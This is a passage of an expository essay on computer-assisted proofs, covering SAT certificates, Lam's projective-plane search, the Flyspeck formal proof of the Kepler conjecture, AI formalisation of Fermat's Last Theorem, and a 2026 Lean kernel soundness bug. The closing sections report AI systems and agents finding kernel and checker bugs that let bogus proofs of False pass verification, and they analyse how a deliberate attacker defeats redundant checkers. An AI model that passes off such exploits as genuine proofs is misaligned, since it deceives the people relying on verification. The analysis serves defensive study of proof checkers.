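Lam and colleagues thought programming errors were by far the more common kind. To guard against them, they generated the 66 starting arrangements with two different programs and checked them by hand. They ran a slower, simpler program on a few selected tables and got the same counts. While listing the partial tables, they predicted how often each one should turn up and compared the prediction with the actual number. None of these checks suggested an error. But another person could check the result only by repeating the search, and Lam and colleagues asked for someone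 to do that.

### How a program can certify that there is no solution

A SAT solver takes a formula of true/false variables and decides whether any choice of values makes it true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Take two variables, x and y, and these four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

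Each of the four ways to choose the values violates one clause, so the formula has no solution. Listing all the choices is impractical for thousands of variables. A certificate shows that a formula has no solution without listing them, and for this formula it needs only two lines.

The first line is the new clause "x". To test it, a checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 forces y to be false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true, and the checker adds "x" to the list as clause 5.

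The second line is the empty clause, which contains no alternatives and so can never hold. This time the checker starts with no assumptions. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 forces y to be false. This contradiction completes the refutation.

The checker only follows values that the clauses force, which is easy to program, and it rejects any line that fails the test. If clause 2 were missing, assuming that x is false would only force y to be true, and the checker would reject the line "x". This would be correct, because the other three clauses are satisfied when x is false and y is true.

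Certificates for real problems mostly consist of lines like these. The standard format, DRAT, also allows a line to delete a clause. A line can also add a clause that doesn't follow from the others, provided a further test shows that adding it can't make a solvable formula unsolvable.

### The Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple consists of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether the whole numbers can be divided into two classes so that neither contains a complete triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that they cannot. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided this way, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The hard part is proving the claim about 7,825, since a computer can confirm the claim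 about 7,824 by checking a given division in a second.

The encoding gives each number i a variable $x_i$, which is true if i is in one class and false if it is in the other. Each triple contributes two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are "$x_3$ or $x_4$ or $x_5$" and "not $x_3$ or not $x_4$ or not $x_5$", which prevent the three numbers from all sharing a class. The formula for 7,825 has 18,944 clauses but only 6,494 variables, because some numbers belong to no triple.

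Heule and colleagues then simplified the formula by dropping any triple containing a number that occurs in no other triple. Once all the other numbers have a class, that number can be placed so that the triple isn't all in one class. Repeating this step leaves 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses. Because the two classes are interchangeable, they could also fix the class of one number in advance, and they chose 2,520, which occurs in the most clauses.

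They split the problem into a million subproblems to spread the work over many processors. Each subproblem is the same formula with between 12 and 49 numbers already assigned to a class. A program then split every subproblem again, producing billions of pieces in total. The computation took about 35,000 CPU hours, or two days on 800 processor cores.

For each subproblem, the solver wrote a certificate showing that the assigned classes lead to a contradiction. Another certificate shows that the million subproblems cover every possibility, and another justifies the simplifications. Joined end to end, they form a single certificate for the original formula. This removes most of Lam's worry about hardware. If a flipped bit had made the solver abandon a branch, the certificate would have had a gap, and the checker would have rejected it. A hardware error during the check could still make the checker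 accept a faulty certificate, but anyone can repeat the check on a different machine.

The certificate takes up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that records only how they divided the problem. Anyone can use this file to regenerate the certificate in about 13,000 CPU hours and check it in about 16,000 more.

From a human point of view, they write, such certificates are "a giant heap of random information". They did find a partial reason why 7,825 is the limit. Once 2,520 has its class, every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in that same class, and 625 and 7,800 in the other. But

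$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 7825^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2,$$

so 7,825 completes a triple whichever class it joins. This explains the last step well. That those four numbers have no freedom is something only the computation shows.

Because the checker could also have bugs, computer scientists have used proof assistants to prove some checkers correct, such as cake_lpr (Subercaseaux, Nawrocki and colleagues, *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number*, 2024). Heule relied on a formally verified checker in 2018, when he computed the fifth Schur number. He showed that the numbers from 1 to 160 can be divided into five classes so that no class contains two (possibly equal) numbers and their sum, and that the numbers from 1 to 161 cannot. The certificate for 161 is two petabytes, ten times the size of the one for the triples.

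### Lam's search, run again

Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, used SAT solvers to repeat the weight 19 search, this time producing certificates. Roy had already confirmed the plane's nonexistence in 2011 with his own search programs, but those left no certificates either. The new search also found no plane, but its intermediate results differed from those of the earlier searches.

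All three searches found the same 66 starting arrangements. For the 45 cases that needed a search, Lam's group had listed 639,624 partial tables and Bright and colleagues found 639,075. The difference of 549 is the net result of larger differences that partly cancel out. The counts match in 37 cases and differ in eight. The older count is higher in seven of the eight, and in one of those it is exactly double, 1,010 against 505. If the extra tables were duplicates, they only lengthened the search. In the remaining case the older count is 5,958 and the newer one 8,040. If the newer count is right, at least 2,082 tables are missing from the older one, and a search without them could have missed a plane.

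The code and data from both earlier searches are gone, so nobody knows what went wrong, or whether the fault was in the search or only in the published figures. The discrepancy arose in the listing of partial tables, the stage at which Lam's group compared predicted and actual counts. Roy's total matches neither of the others. Bright adds that the SAT solver found a 51-column piece of a plane that Roy's search had supposedly excluded. In *A Nonexistence Certificate for Projective Planes of Order Ten with Weight 15 Codewords* (2019), Bright, Cheung and colleagues similarly found partial planes that earlier searches had missed because of bugs.

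The earlier searches seem to have reached the right answer despite errors. Roy's confirmation was weaker evidence than it appeared, because a faulty search for something that does not exist will usually still give the correct result. The searches failed the much stricter test of comparing intermediate counts rather than answers.

The main certificates for weight 19 total about 110 tebibytes. They took roughly 16,600 core hours to find and 33,000 to check. Bright and colleagues used a separate program, Traces, to recognise when two partial tables were the same up to reordering. Nobody has to trust Traces when it discards a table, because it supplied the reorderings that match each discarded table to one the search kept, and a simple comparison confirms the match.

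Certificates also exist for the other SAT-based searches. The evidence that no projective plane of order 10 exists is therefore much stronger than it was in 1989. It is still not a formal proof, because Bright and colleagues rely on Carter's theoretical results from 1974, which nobody has formalised, and on unverified scripts that write the formulas for the solver.

### Is it the right formula?

Those scripts matter because someone still has to show that the clauses describe the intended problem. This is easy for the Pythagorean triples, since the program that writes the formula is only 19 lines long. Cruz-Filipe and coauthors later verified the solution in Coq. Showing this can be much harder in geometry, as in the empty hexagon problem.

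Heule and Scheucher used a SAT solver and 17,300 CPU hours to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Horton showed in 1983 that no number of points guarantees such an empty polygon with seven or more sides. Points can have any coordinates, but a SAT formula has only finitely many variables, so the encoding has to leave the coordinates out.

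The encoding records only whether the path from p to q to r turns clockwise or anticlockwise, for any three points p, q and r. One true/false variable can express each turn, and thirty points contain 4,060 sets of three. The proof must then show that the turns alone determine whether there is an empty hexagon.

Subercaseaux and colleagues prove this by reducing it to triangles. Six points form an empty convex hexagon exactly when each of the 20 triangles with corners among them contains no other point of the set. If the hexagon is convex and empty, the triangles are empty because they lie inside it. If the six points do not form an empty convex hexagon, then either another point lies inside the shape they enclose, or one of the six lies inside the shape enclosed by the other five. Carathéodory's theorem implies that this point also lies inside a triangle formed by three of the shape's corners,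 so one of the 20 triangles is not empty. Whether a point lies inside a triangle depends only on turns.

Heule and Scheucher had used this translation with only a sketch of a proof. Subercaseaux and colleagues found that the sketch relied heavily on intuition and left several gaps. They filled the gaps in Lean, starting from the standard definition of a convex hull in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They also proved correct the far more compact formula that Heule and Scheucher needed in practice. They then ran a SAT solver on the formula produced by their verified encoding program, and a verified checker certified the result. To understand the theorem's statement, a reader needs only a few short definitions, of convexity, emptiness and points in general position.

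Some newer certificates lack a proof of this kind. In 2025 Li, Duggan, Bright and Ganesh certified the values of two Ramsey numbers. One result is that any group of 28 people includes either three who all know each other or eight of whom no two know each other, whereas a group of 27 need not. McKay and Zhang had proved the claim about 28 in 1992 by a computer search that others had to take on trust. The new certificate is 5.8 gibibytes long, and checking it took six hours. With nine mutual strangers instead of eight, the number rises from 28 to 36, and the certificate grows to 289 gibibytes. Bright points out that people no longer need to trust the search code for these results but still have to trust the encodings. He hopes that someone will eventually verify the encodings in a proof assistant such as Lean.

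### Random tests and long deductions

Lam's error estimate is also useful in a dispute about proofs that involve chance by design. De Mol treats these as a separate kind of computer "proof" and uses the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers as her example. To test an odd number n, a program picks a random number a below n and does a short calculation with it. A prime n always passes, while a composite n passes for at most a quarter of the possible choices of a. A composite number therefore passes k independent rounds with probability at most $1/4^k$, which is less than one in a million after ten rounds.

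The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that mathematicians have no good reason to reject such evidence while accepting long deductive proofs. Long proofs can contain undetected mistakes, so they aren't certain either, and the randomised test may well be more reliable.

Lam's search is a good test of this argument because Lam quantified part of the risk. In his worst case, three hardware errors would hide an existing plane with a probability of about 6 in a million. After nine rounds, the primality test has a less than 4 in a million chance of passing a composite number, and each further round takes almost no extra computing time. On these figures, Fallis is right. Programming errors strengthen his case, since the primality test is a very short program, while the counts from Lam's search disagree with later ones for reasons nobody can now discover.

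Kenny Easwaran's 2009 reply does not dispute the probabilities, but holds that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, meaning that an expert can become convinced by considering the steps alone, without relying on the writer's word. The record of a randomised test is not transferable in this sense. For example, 2,047 is 23 × 89, yet it passes the Miller–Rabin test for a = 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. Someone could publish those ten successful rounds as strong evidence that 2,047 is prime. Every calculation would be correct, but a reader could not tell from the calculations whether the ten numbers were drawn at random or chosen because they would pass. If she reran the test with her own random numbers, she would be convinced by her own experiment rather than by the published argument.

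By Easwaran's standard, Lam's search does no better than the primality test, even though it involved no deliberate randomness. The 1989 paper contains tables of counts but not the steps behind them, so readers had to trust the search or repeat it. A SAT certificate contains the steps, and each line can be checked separately, so it doesn't matter who found them or whether the solver made random choices.

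No expert can read 200 terabytes, so Tymoczko's complaint about surveyability still applies. The certificate is transferable only if an expert may use a program to read it. But she can choose or write that program herself, and she needs to trust it only to follow forced values correctly. Readers of Lam's paper, by contrast, had to trust a large, highly optimised search program that they could not run.

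## The Kepler conjecture: referees, then a formal proof

Lam's search dealt with finitely many possibilities. The Kepler conjecture is about spheres whose positions can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so a program that helps prove it must handle continuous ranges of numbers. Referees for a leading journal spent years trying to check the proof and could not finish.

The Kepler conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74.05%. The face-centred cubic packing, the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, reaches this density. Johannes Kepler claimed in a 1611 booklet that no arrangement is denser. Gauss knew that this is true of lattices, in which the centres form a regular grid, so the difficulty lies with irregular arrangements. Shifting some of the pyramid's layers so that they rest in different hollows gives infinitely many other packings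 of the same density (Hales 2024, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*).

Irregular arrangements are hard to rule out because they can be denser than the pyramid in places. Each sphere has a region of space closer to its centre than to any other centre. In the pyramid, every such region is a rhombic dodecahedron, which has 12 diamond-shaped faces. But 12 spheres can be arranged around another so that its region is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller. A proof has to show that any such gain in density around one sphere is lost around others.

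### Three computations

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. They found a way of dividing up space that reduced the conjecture to a claim about one sphere and the spheres close to it. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give this claim in a later and simpler form. Let every sphere have radius 1, so that any two centres are at least 2 apart. If a neighbour's centre is at a distance t from the central one, with t between 2 and 2.52, give it the weight

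$$\frac{2.52-t}{0.52}.$$

The weight is 1 when the spheres touch and falls to 0 at a distance of 2.52. The claim is that the weights never add up to more than 12. In the pyramid, each sphere touches 12 others, so the total is exactly 12. Proving the claim for clusters of at most 15 neighbours is enough.

Hales and Ferguson supposed that some cluster was a counterexample and used computers to derive a contradiction. One program listed the forms that the cluster could take. Each form is a graph drawn without crossings, with a vertex for each neighbouring sphere. The geometry of a counterexample forces its graph to satisfy many conditions, and Hales calls a graph that satisfies them "tame". The original list of graphs had 5,128 entries.

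Another program tried to eliminate each graph on the list. The distances and angles in a cluster have to satisfy many conditions, most of which are nonlinear and hard to solve together. The program replaced them with looser linear conditions. For example, the conditions x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 can be loosened by replacing x² with a new variable y and requiring only that y ≥ 4. Then x + y is at least 6, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3. Any solution of the original conditions would also satisfy the looser ones, so if the looser ones have no solution, neither do the originals. Computers can quickly check whether the linear conditions have a solution, using linear programming. If they do, the original conditions may or may not have one, so the program divides the problem into cases and tries again.

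The remaining computation proved about a thousand nonlinear inequalities that the rest of the argument depends on. Most have six or fewer variables, because six edge lengths determine the shape of a tetrahedron. Each must hold for every combination of values in a given range.

### Proving an inequality over a whole region

The ranges used in interval arithmetic, which protected Platt and Trudgian's count of zeros from rounding errors, can also cover every point of a region at once. If x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d, then x − y lies between a − d and b − c.

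Hales and colleagues use the function x − arctan x as an example, where arctan x is the angle, in radians, whose tangent is x. Suppose we want to prove that this function is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over this range arctan x rises from about 0.7854 to about 1.1071, so it always lies in the interval [0.785, 1.108]. Subtracting gives

$$[1,\,2]-[0.785,\,1.108]=[-0.108,\;1.215].$$

This interval contains every value of the function, but it also contains negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the claim. The bound is too loose because its lower end combines x = 1 with the arctangent of 2, and x can't be 1 and 2 at once. The same thing happens with x − x, which is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

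The remedy is to split the range. At 1.5 the arctangent is between 0.982 and 0.983, so the two halves give

$$[1,\,1.5]-[0.785,\,0.983]=[0.017,\;0.715],$$
$$[1.5,\,2]-[0.982,\,1.108]=[0.392,\;1.018].$$

Both intervals contain only positive numbers, which proves the claim for all infinitely many values of x. If either half had failed, the program would have split it again.

Splitting takes much more computation with more variables, since halving the range of each of six variables produces 64 boxes. Hales and Ferguson therefore used the function's slope as well. At x = 1.5 the function is at least 0.517 and its slope is at most 0.693. Its second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, is at most 0.5 in size between 1 and 2. Every point in the range is within 0.5 of the middle, so the function can differ from its middle value by at most 0.693 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5², or about 0.409.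 It is therefore at least 0.108 everywhere in the range, and no split is necessary.

Most of the computing time goes on small boxes where a function comes very close to 0. In a few of the inequalities the function actually reaches 0 at a corner of its box, and splitting would go on for ever. For these, Hales and colleagues calculated the value at the corner exactly and used slopes to show that the function has the right sign nearby. (Some neural network verifiers bound a network's outputs in a similar way.)

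### Twelve referees

The *Annals of Mathematics* invited Hales to submit the proof in 1998. According to the mathematics magazine *Plus*, it consisted of 250 pages of argument and more than 3 gigabytes of code and data. A panel of 12 referees started work in 1999 and gave up after four years. Gábor Fejes Tóth, who led them, said he was 99% certain the proof was correct but that they could not certify all of it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, had hoped a complete check would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs. "We failed," he told a meeting at the Royal Society in 2004. He added that the proof had been right everywhere the referees looked, but that there was too much for them to check it all.

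The code would have been hard to check even with more time. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, count more than 50,000 lines by Hales and another 137,000 by Ferguson, although Ferguson's total includes much copying. The 1997 program for the four colour theorem had fewer than 3,000. Because the computers of the 1990s could barely finish the job, Hales and Ferguson had optimised their code heavily, often without comments. To make the intervals round outwards, the programs changed the processor's rounding direction in at least 400 places, and a mistake in any of them could affect the calculations that followed. Some computations cited in the text were difficult even to find in the code.

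The *Annals* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full version in 2006. Reports differ on how the *Annals* dealt with the referees' doubts. According to *Science* news (2005), the *Annals* added a disclaimer that nobody could verify the proof absolutely. *Plus* had reported that the journal decided to print the theoretical part, which the referees had checked, and leave the computer part to a more specialised journal.

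The journal also changed its rules. On the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page, the editors promise to referee the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the traditional way, but warn that they may not check the computer part line by line. Instead, they examine how the mathematicians guarded against errors, such as by using interval arithmetic to control rounding errors and repeating calculations to catch machine errors. Hales and Ferguson had taken precautions of this kind by each writing his own programs for the inequalities and comparing the results.

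### What refereeing certifies

The figure of 99% describes how confident the referees were, not a measured error rate. Checking samples gives limited protection when every part of a proof is necessary. If exactly one of a thousand inequalities is false, a referee who checks a hundred at random will miss it nine times out of ten. The referees had better grounds for confidence than random checks, because they had studied the strategy and could judge whether it was likely to work, but that judgement doesn't show that every step is correct.

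The referees missed several errors. While rewriting the proof in more detail, Hales found that the published argument for treating certain regions as simple polygons was incomplete. The repair takes up about 13 pages of the 2009 revision. The revision also lists dozens of smaller corrections. One constant was ten times too large, the published version had dropped a definition, and one lemma relied on a theorem that did not imply it.

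These mistakes were in the part of the proof that people can read. The list of graphs turned out to be complete, even though the referees had only glanced at the 2,000 lines of Java that produced it. It contained duplicates and graphs that were not tame, but these only created extra work. Code isn't necessarily safer than prose, though. The Java program had a bug, but the original run happened never to use the faulty part.

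Other published proofs have had worse problems. Examples include Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem and Wu-Yi Hsiang's claimed proof of the Kepler conjecture, which appeared in a journal in 1993 and which most mathematicians reject. Hales published explicit counterexamples to parts of Hsiang's proof. Mathematicians declared the classification of the finite simple groups complete in 1980 but did not finish it until 2004. David Goldschmidt, who worked on the classification, told *Science* that refereeing breaks down when a paper reaches hundreds or thousands of pages. Experts can also catch errors before publication, as they did when they found a gap in Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People remember these cases because the theorems are famous, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary published proofs are wrong.

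The gap in Hales and Ferguson's proof could be repaired, like the one in Wiles's, and the conjecture is true. So the referees seem to have been right about the theorem, though they missed errors in the proof. This suggests that mathematicians have good reason to rely on a refereed result, but much less reason to assume that every line of the paper is correct.

### Flyspeck

Hales grew frustrated with the delay and in January 2003 announced a project to write a formal proof instead. He called it Flyspeck, a word that contains the letters F, P and K in order, for "Formal Proof of the Kepler conjecture". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich, Hanoi and elsewhere finished the project in 2014, after about 20 work-years.

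Much of this time went into changing the proof. Hales's way of dividing up space was so complicated that the detailed text grew to almost 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. He adopted a different division, proposed by Christian Marchal in 2007, which required more cases and longer computations but shortened the text to about 300 pages. Flyspeck therefore verified a new proof with the same general outline as the old one. Hales and colleagues say they can't claim that the original proof or its code is free of errors.

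The official account of the project, which appeared in a journal in 2017, gives the size of each part.

| Part of the proof | Proof assistant | What had to be checked | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written argument | HOL Light | About 300 pages of text | About 5 hours |
| List of graphs | Isabelle | That a list of 18,762 graphs includes every tame one | A few hours |
| Linear programs | HOL Light | 43,078 problems | About 15 hours |
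| Nonlinear inequalities | HOL Light | More than 23,000, after splitting the original ones | About 5,000 processor-hours |

For the graphs, Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote the Java program inside Isabelle's logic, proved that it could not miss a tame graph, and ran it. The new proof uses a broader definition of "tame", so its list is longer than the original.

The linear programs have short certificates. For example, the conditions x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5 can't all hold. If we multiply the second by 1.42 and add it to the first, y disappears and we get 2.42x ≤ 11.67. So x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. An ordinary program finds the multiplier 1.42, and HOL Light only has to do the multiplication and the addition.

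Alexey Solovyev used the same division of labour for the inequalities. A fast, unverified program worked out where to split each region, and HOL Light then proved the bound on every piece. HOL Light's kernel checked every sum and product in these proofs as a theorem, without using the processor's floating-point arithmetic. This is why the calculation took thousands of hours, while Hales's ordinary program needed only about ten. A group at Radboud University repeated the calculation on other machines and got identical results.

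The project corrected hundreds of small errors. The gap that Hales had already found in the written argument was the most serious. The bug in the Java program caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs, so it would have mattered if Hales had simply reused the program.

### What still had to be trusted

When the project finished, Hales said of referees that "their opinion about the correctness of the proof no longer matters", a remark discussed in M-Phi's *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014). Hales and colleagues are more careful in the official account, where they write that checking a formal proof still takes human oversight, but that only a small part of it requires expertise in the subject.

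That part is the statement. The formal version says that for every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres within a distance r of the origin is at most

$$\frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}}+c\,r^2.$$

Dividing by r³ shows that this is the Kepler conjecture. Because the spheres have radius 1, the number of centres divided by r³ is roughly the share of a large container that the spheres fill. The bound becomes π/√18 + c/r, and the term c/r, which allows for spheres near the container's wall, approaches zero as the container grows. Hales and colleagues chose to count spheres so that readers would not have to check a formal definition of volume. They also proved a theorem confirming that the terms in the statement have their usual meanings, including that π is the number given by the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …).

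The kernel of HOL Light is a few hundred lines long, and a related proof assistant, HOL Zero, rechecked the main part of the proof. This is strong protection against a soundness bug, but it doesn't cover the whole proof, because the result about graphs was proved in Isabelle. Someone translated its statement and definitions by hand into HOL Light, which treats the result as an assumption. If the translation had changed the meaning, both proof assistants would still have accepted their parts, but the combined theorem could be unproved. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. The risk seems small, because translating definitions requires no new mathematics and anyone can compare the two versions. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and others took steps towards redoing this part in HOL Light. Solovyev's experiments suggest that redoing it would take about 3,000 hours of computing.

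The project also took two shortcuts to save time. Isabelle translated the graph program into an ordinary programming language and accepted its output, so the result relies on that translation and on the compiler. Hales and colleagues verified the inequalities in many separate sessions, so they modified HOL Light to accept theorems from other sessions without repeating their proofs. The modified version checks that both sessions define every term in the same way, but it is an additional program to trust. Mark Adams, who audited the project, recommends that an auditor assume the people who wrote a formal proof meant to deceive. Under that assumption, showing that an accidental error is unlikely is not enough, because someone could have exploited a flaw on purpose.

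### The cost of a formal proof

In 2005, *Science* reported that people using proof assistants could formalise about one textbook page a week. Flyspeck was slower, at about 133 hours a page (20 work-years of 2,000 hours each for 300 pages), although this includes verifying the programs and revising the proof. Few mathematicians would spend that long formalising a result they already believed.

AI systems had changed this by September 2026. On 4 September, the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had written a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the proof took 11 days and is 13 million lines long, about 26 times the length of Flyspeck. People reportedly gave only occasional high-level guidance. *Claude формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы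 Ферма за 11 дней* (2026) adds that dozens of agents worked in parallel and produced about 6 billion tokens (fragments of text).

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem and expected it to take years longer. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulated Anthropic and explained that its proof follows a 1995 account of Wiles's argument, whereas his project uses a more modern one.

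Claude's 11 days cannot fairly be compared with Flyspeck's 11 years. Claude started with Mathlib, which people had spent years building, and with a proof that experts had studied for three decades. The Flyspeck team had to develop much of the geometry it needed, formalise a proof that referees had been unable to finish checking, and carry out enormous calculations inside a proof assistant. The 11 days also exclude Anthropic's earlier failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's substantive lines.

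A few days later OpenAI released a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, together with a Lean version that took 17 hours. John D. Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that formalizing the proof by hand would take 132,800 person-hours. He starts from the old rate of 40 hours per textbook page and guesses that a research page takes 20 times as long. At Flyspeck's rate the total would be about 22,000 hours, so his guess may be several times too high. He also compares person-hours with elapsed time, during which many machines can work at once. Even so, the effort required has fallen dramatically under almost any plausible assumptions.

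Buzzard expects easier formalisation to remove errors from the existing literature and reduce referees' work, according to Math Scholar's *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. It could have spared Hales's referees most of their four years. They would still have had to confirm that the formal statement matched the Kepler conjecture, which takes about as long whether the proof has half a million lines or 13 million. But as more proofs go unread, more depends on the proof assistant's kernel, and a single soundness bug there could affect all of them.

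## The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. In nearly a century nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. Kumar had worked with an AI system, and his proof contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

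On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan showed that the proof was worthless by reducing it to a short proof of False, the proposition that stands for a contradiction in Lean. Everything follows from a contradiction, so the same method could also have proved the Collatz conjecture, or that 1 = 2. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reproduces much of the postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. According to Lean's release notes (2026), they released the repaired version, 4.32.2, the same day.

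### The check that the kernel skipped

Every meaningful expression in Lean has a type. The type of 7 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the proposition it proves. To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the whole expression from the types of its parts and compares the result with the theorem's statement. Some expressions, such as one that applies 7 to 3 as if 7 were a function, have no type. The kernel has to reject these wherever they occur, because a later step might treat such an expression as a proof of anything.

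Definitions need the same care. Authors define many types inductively, by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of a natural number. We could define a tree as a node that carries a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the type being defined, "tree", occurs inside another type, "list of trees". The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type to stand for "list of trees", then checking the two types as if the author had defined them together.

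"List of" takes a parameter, the type of the entries. In a list of trees, each entry is a tree, so the parameter appears in the list's contents and the kernel checks it there. Other types have phantom parameters, which don't appear in their contents. For example, a "measurement" type might take a unit as its parameter, so that Lean rejects adding metres to feet, while each measurement contains only a number. When the kernel generated an auxiliary type from a type like this, it copied the contents but lost the phantom parameter. It therefore didn't type-check the expression supplied as the unit, although that expression remained part of the accepted definition. If the expression was invalid, a later step could use it to derive False.

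The resulting proof depends on no axioms, according to VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. A reader who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

The rules of Lean's logic require the missing check, but the C++ program that implements them lacked it, so de Moura calls this an implementation bug and not a flaw in the theory. Ordinary Lean source couldn't trigger the bug, because the front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, performs the check itself. Triggering it required a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean processes a file and can pass definitions directly to the kernel. A mathematician is therefore very unlikely to have proved something false this way by accident, and the bug gives little reason to doubt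 existing Lean proofs by honest people.

### Two bugs, one proof

Nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had a bug of its own. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a pair, and it names the type of structure it expects. Nanoda did not verify this name. The expression that Lean's kernel never looked at in Kumar's proof was one that nanoda looked at and wrongly accepted. (VulnCheck's entry lists the unverified name as a fault in Lean's kernel as well, whereas de Moura mentions it only for nanoda.)

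Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, so the disproof passed only an outdated version of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

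Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts an invalid proof with probability p. Both accept it with probability p × q, where q is the probability that the second accepts an invalid proof that the first has already accepted. The usual argument for a second checker assumes that their failures are independent, so that q = p. If p is 1 in 1,000, both then accept an invalid proof with probability 1 in a million. If the second checker is a copy of the first, however, q = 1 and it adds nothing. If the checkers share a tenth of their failures, q is at least 0.1, and both fail at least once in 10,000 times, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

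Some evidence about q comes from the Lean Kernel Arena, where Lean's developers (2026) publish results for 36 checkers on the same tests. In the results of 28 November, a C++ checker called lazylean wrongly accepted three of the 97 invalid proofs, and a Rust checker called nanoclo wrongly accepted two. If these failures were independent, the expected number in common would be

$$97 \times \frac{3}{97} \times \frac{2}{97} \approx 0.06.$$

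Both of the proofs that nanoclo wrongly accepted were among the three that lazylean wrongly accepted, and four other checkers also accepted one of those two. The tests are designed to be hard, so they don't measure how often a checker fails on an ordinary proof. But they suggest that programmers working separately tend to make mistakes at the same difficult points.

Checkers can also share a bug because they share code. Lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's checker, had the July bug because its code for handling inductive types was ported from the official kernel.

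According to the notes for Lean's 14 September release (2026), Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False.

One was a shortcut in the kernel's record of which expressions it had found equal. If the kernel had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it also treated A and C as equal. That inference is valid for equality, but the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to identify equal expressions. The shortcut could therefore give a different result from the test, depending on the order in which expressions were compared. An OpenAI agent used this to build two false proofs, and Nanoda rejected both.

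Another bug was in the kernel's test of whether an expression is a proposition. When the kernel could not determine the answer, it assumed "no" instead of rejecting the expression. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof that exploited this, but the developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it. In July, by contrast, nanoda had made the check that lean4lean lacked.

Even with perfect independence, p² applies only to invalid proofs that turn up by accident. Somebody who is looking for a proof that passes both checkers can try many times. With a 1 in a million chance at each attempt, the chance of at least one success in a million attempts is

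$$1-\left(1-10^{-6}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%.$$

This also assumes that the search isn't guided by knowledge of the bugs. Someone who knows of a suitable bug in each checker can write a proof that exploits both and passes every time, even if the bugs are unrelated.

Protection against such a person depends on how often both checkers have an exploitable bug at the same time. If each has one a tenth of the time, and the periods are unrelated, both have one a hundredth of the time. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since Kumar's proof needed two distinct bugs and failed on the current nanoda. This seems right, provided people keep both programs up to date. If Breitner's explanation is correct, however, the periods are related, because each new generation of models may uncover bugs in several checkers at once.

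### Faults elsewhere in the trusted base

A correct kernel can still run on faulty code, and a proof can be correct but leave out part of a program. Several faults from 2026 occurred in different places, and different checks catch them. In this table, "runtime" means the code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program, including the official kernel.

| Fault | What failed | A check that catches it |
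|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters (fixed 28 July) | The kernel's treatment of definitions | An up-to-date nanoda |
| Undeclared variables (fixed 22 July) | The kernel's treatment of definitions | Checking the exported proof in a separate process |
| Overflowing reference counts (fixed in September) | The runtime under the kernel | A kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |
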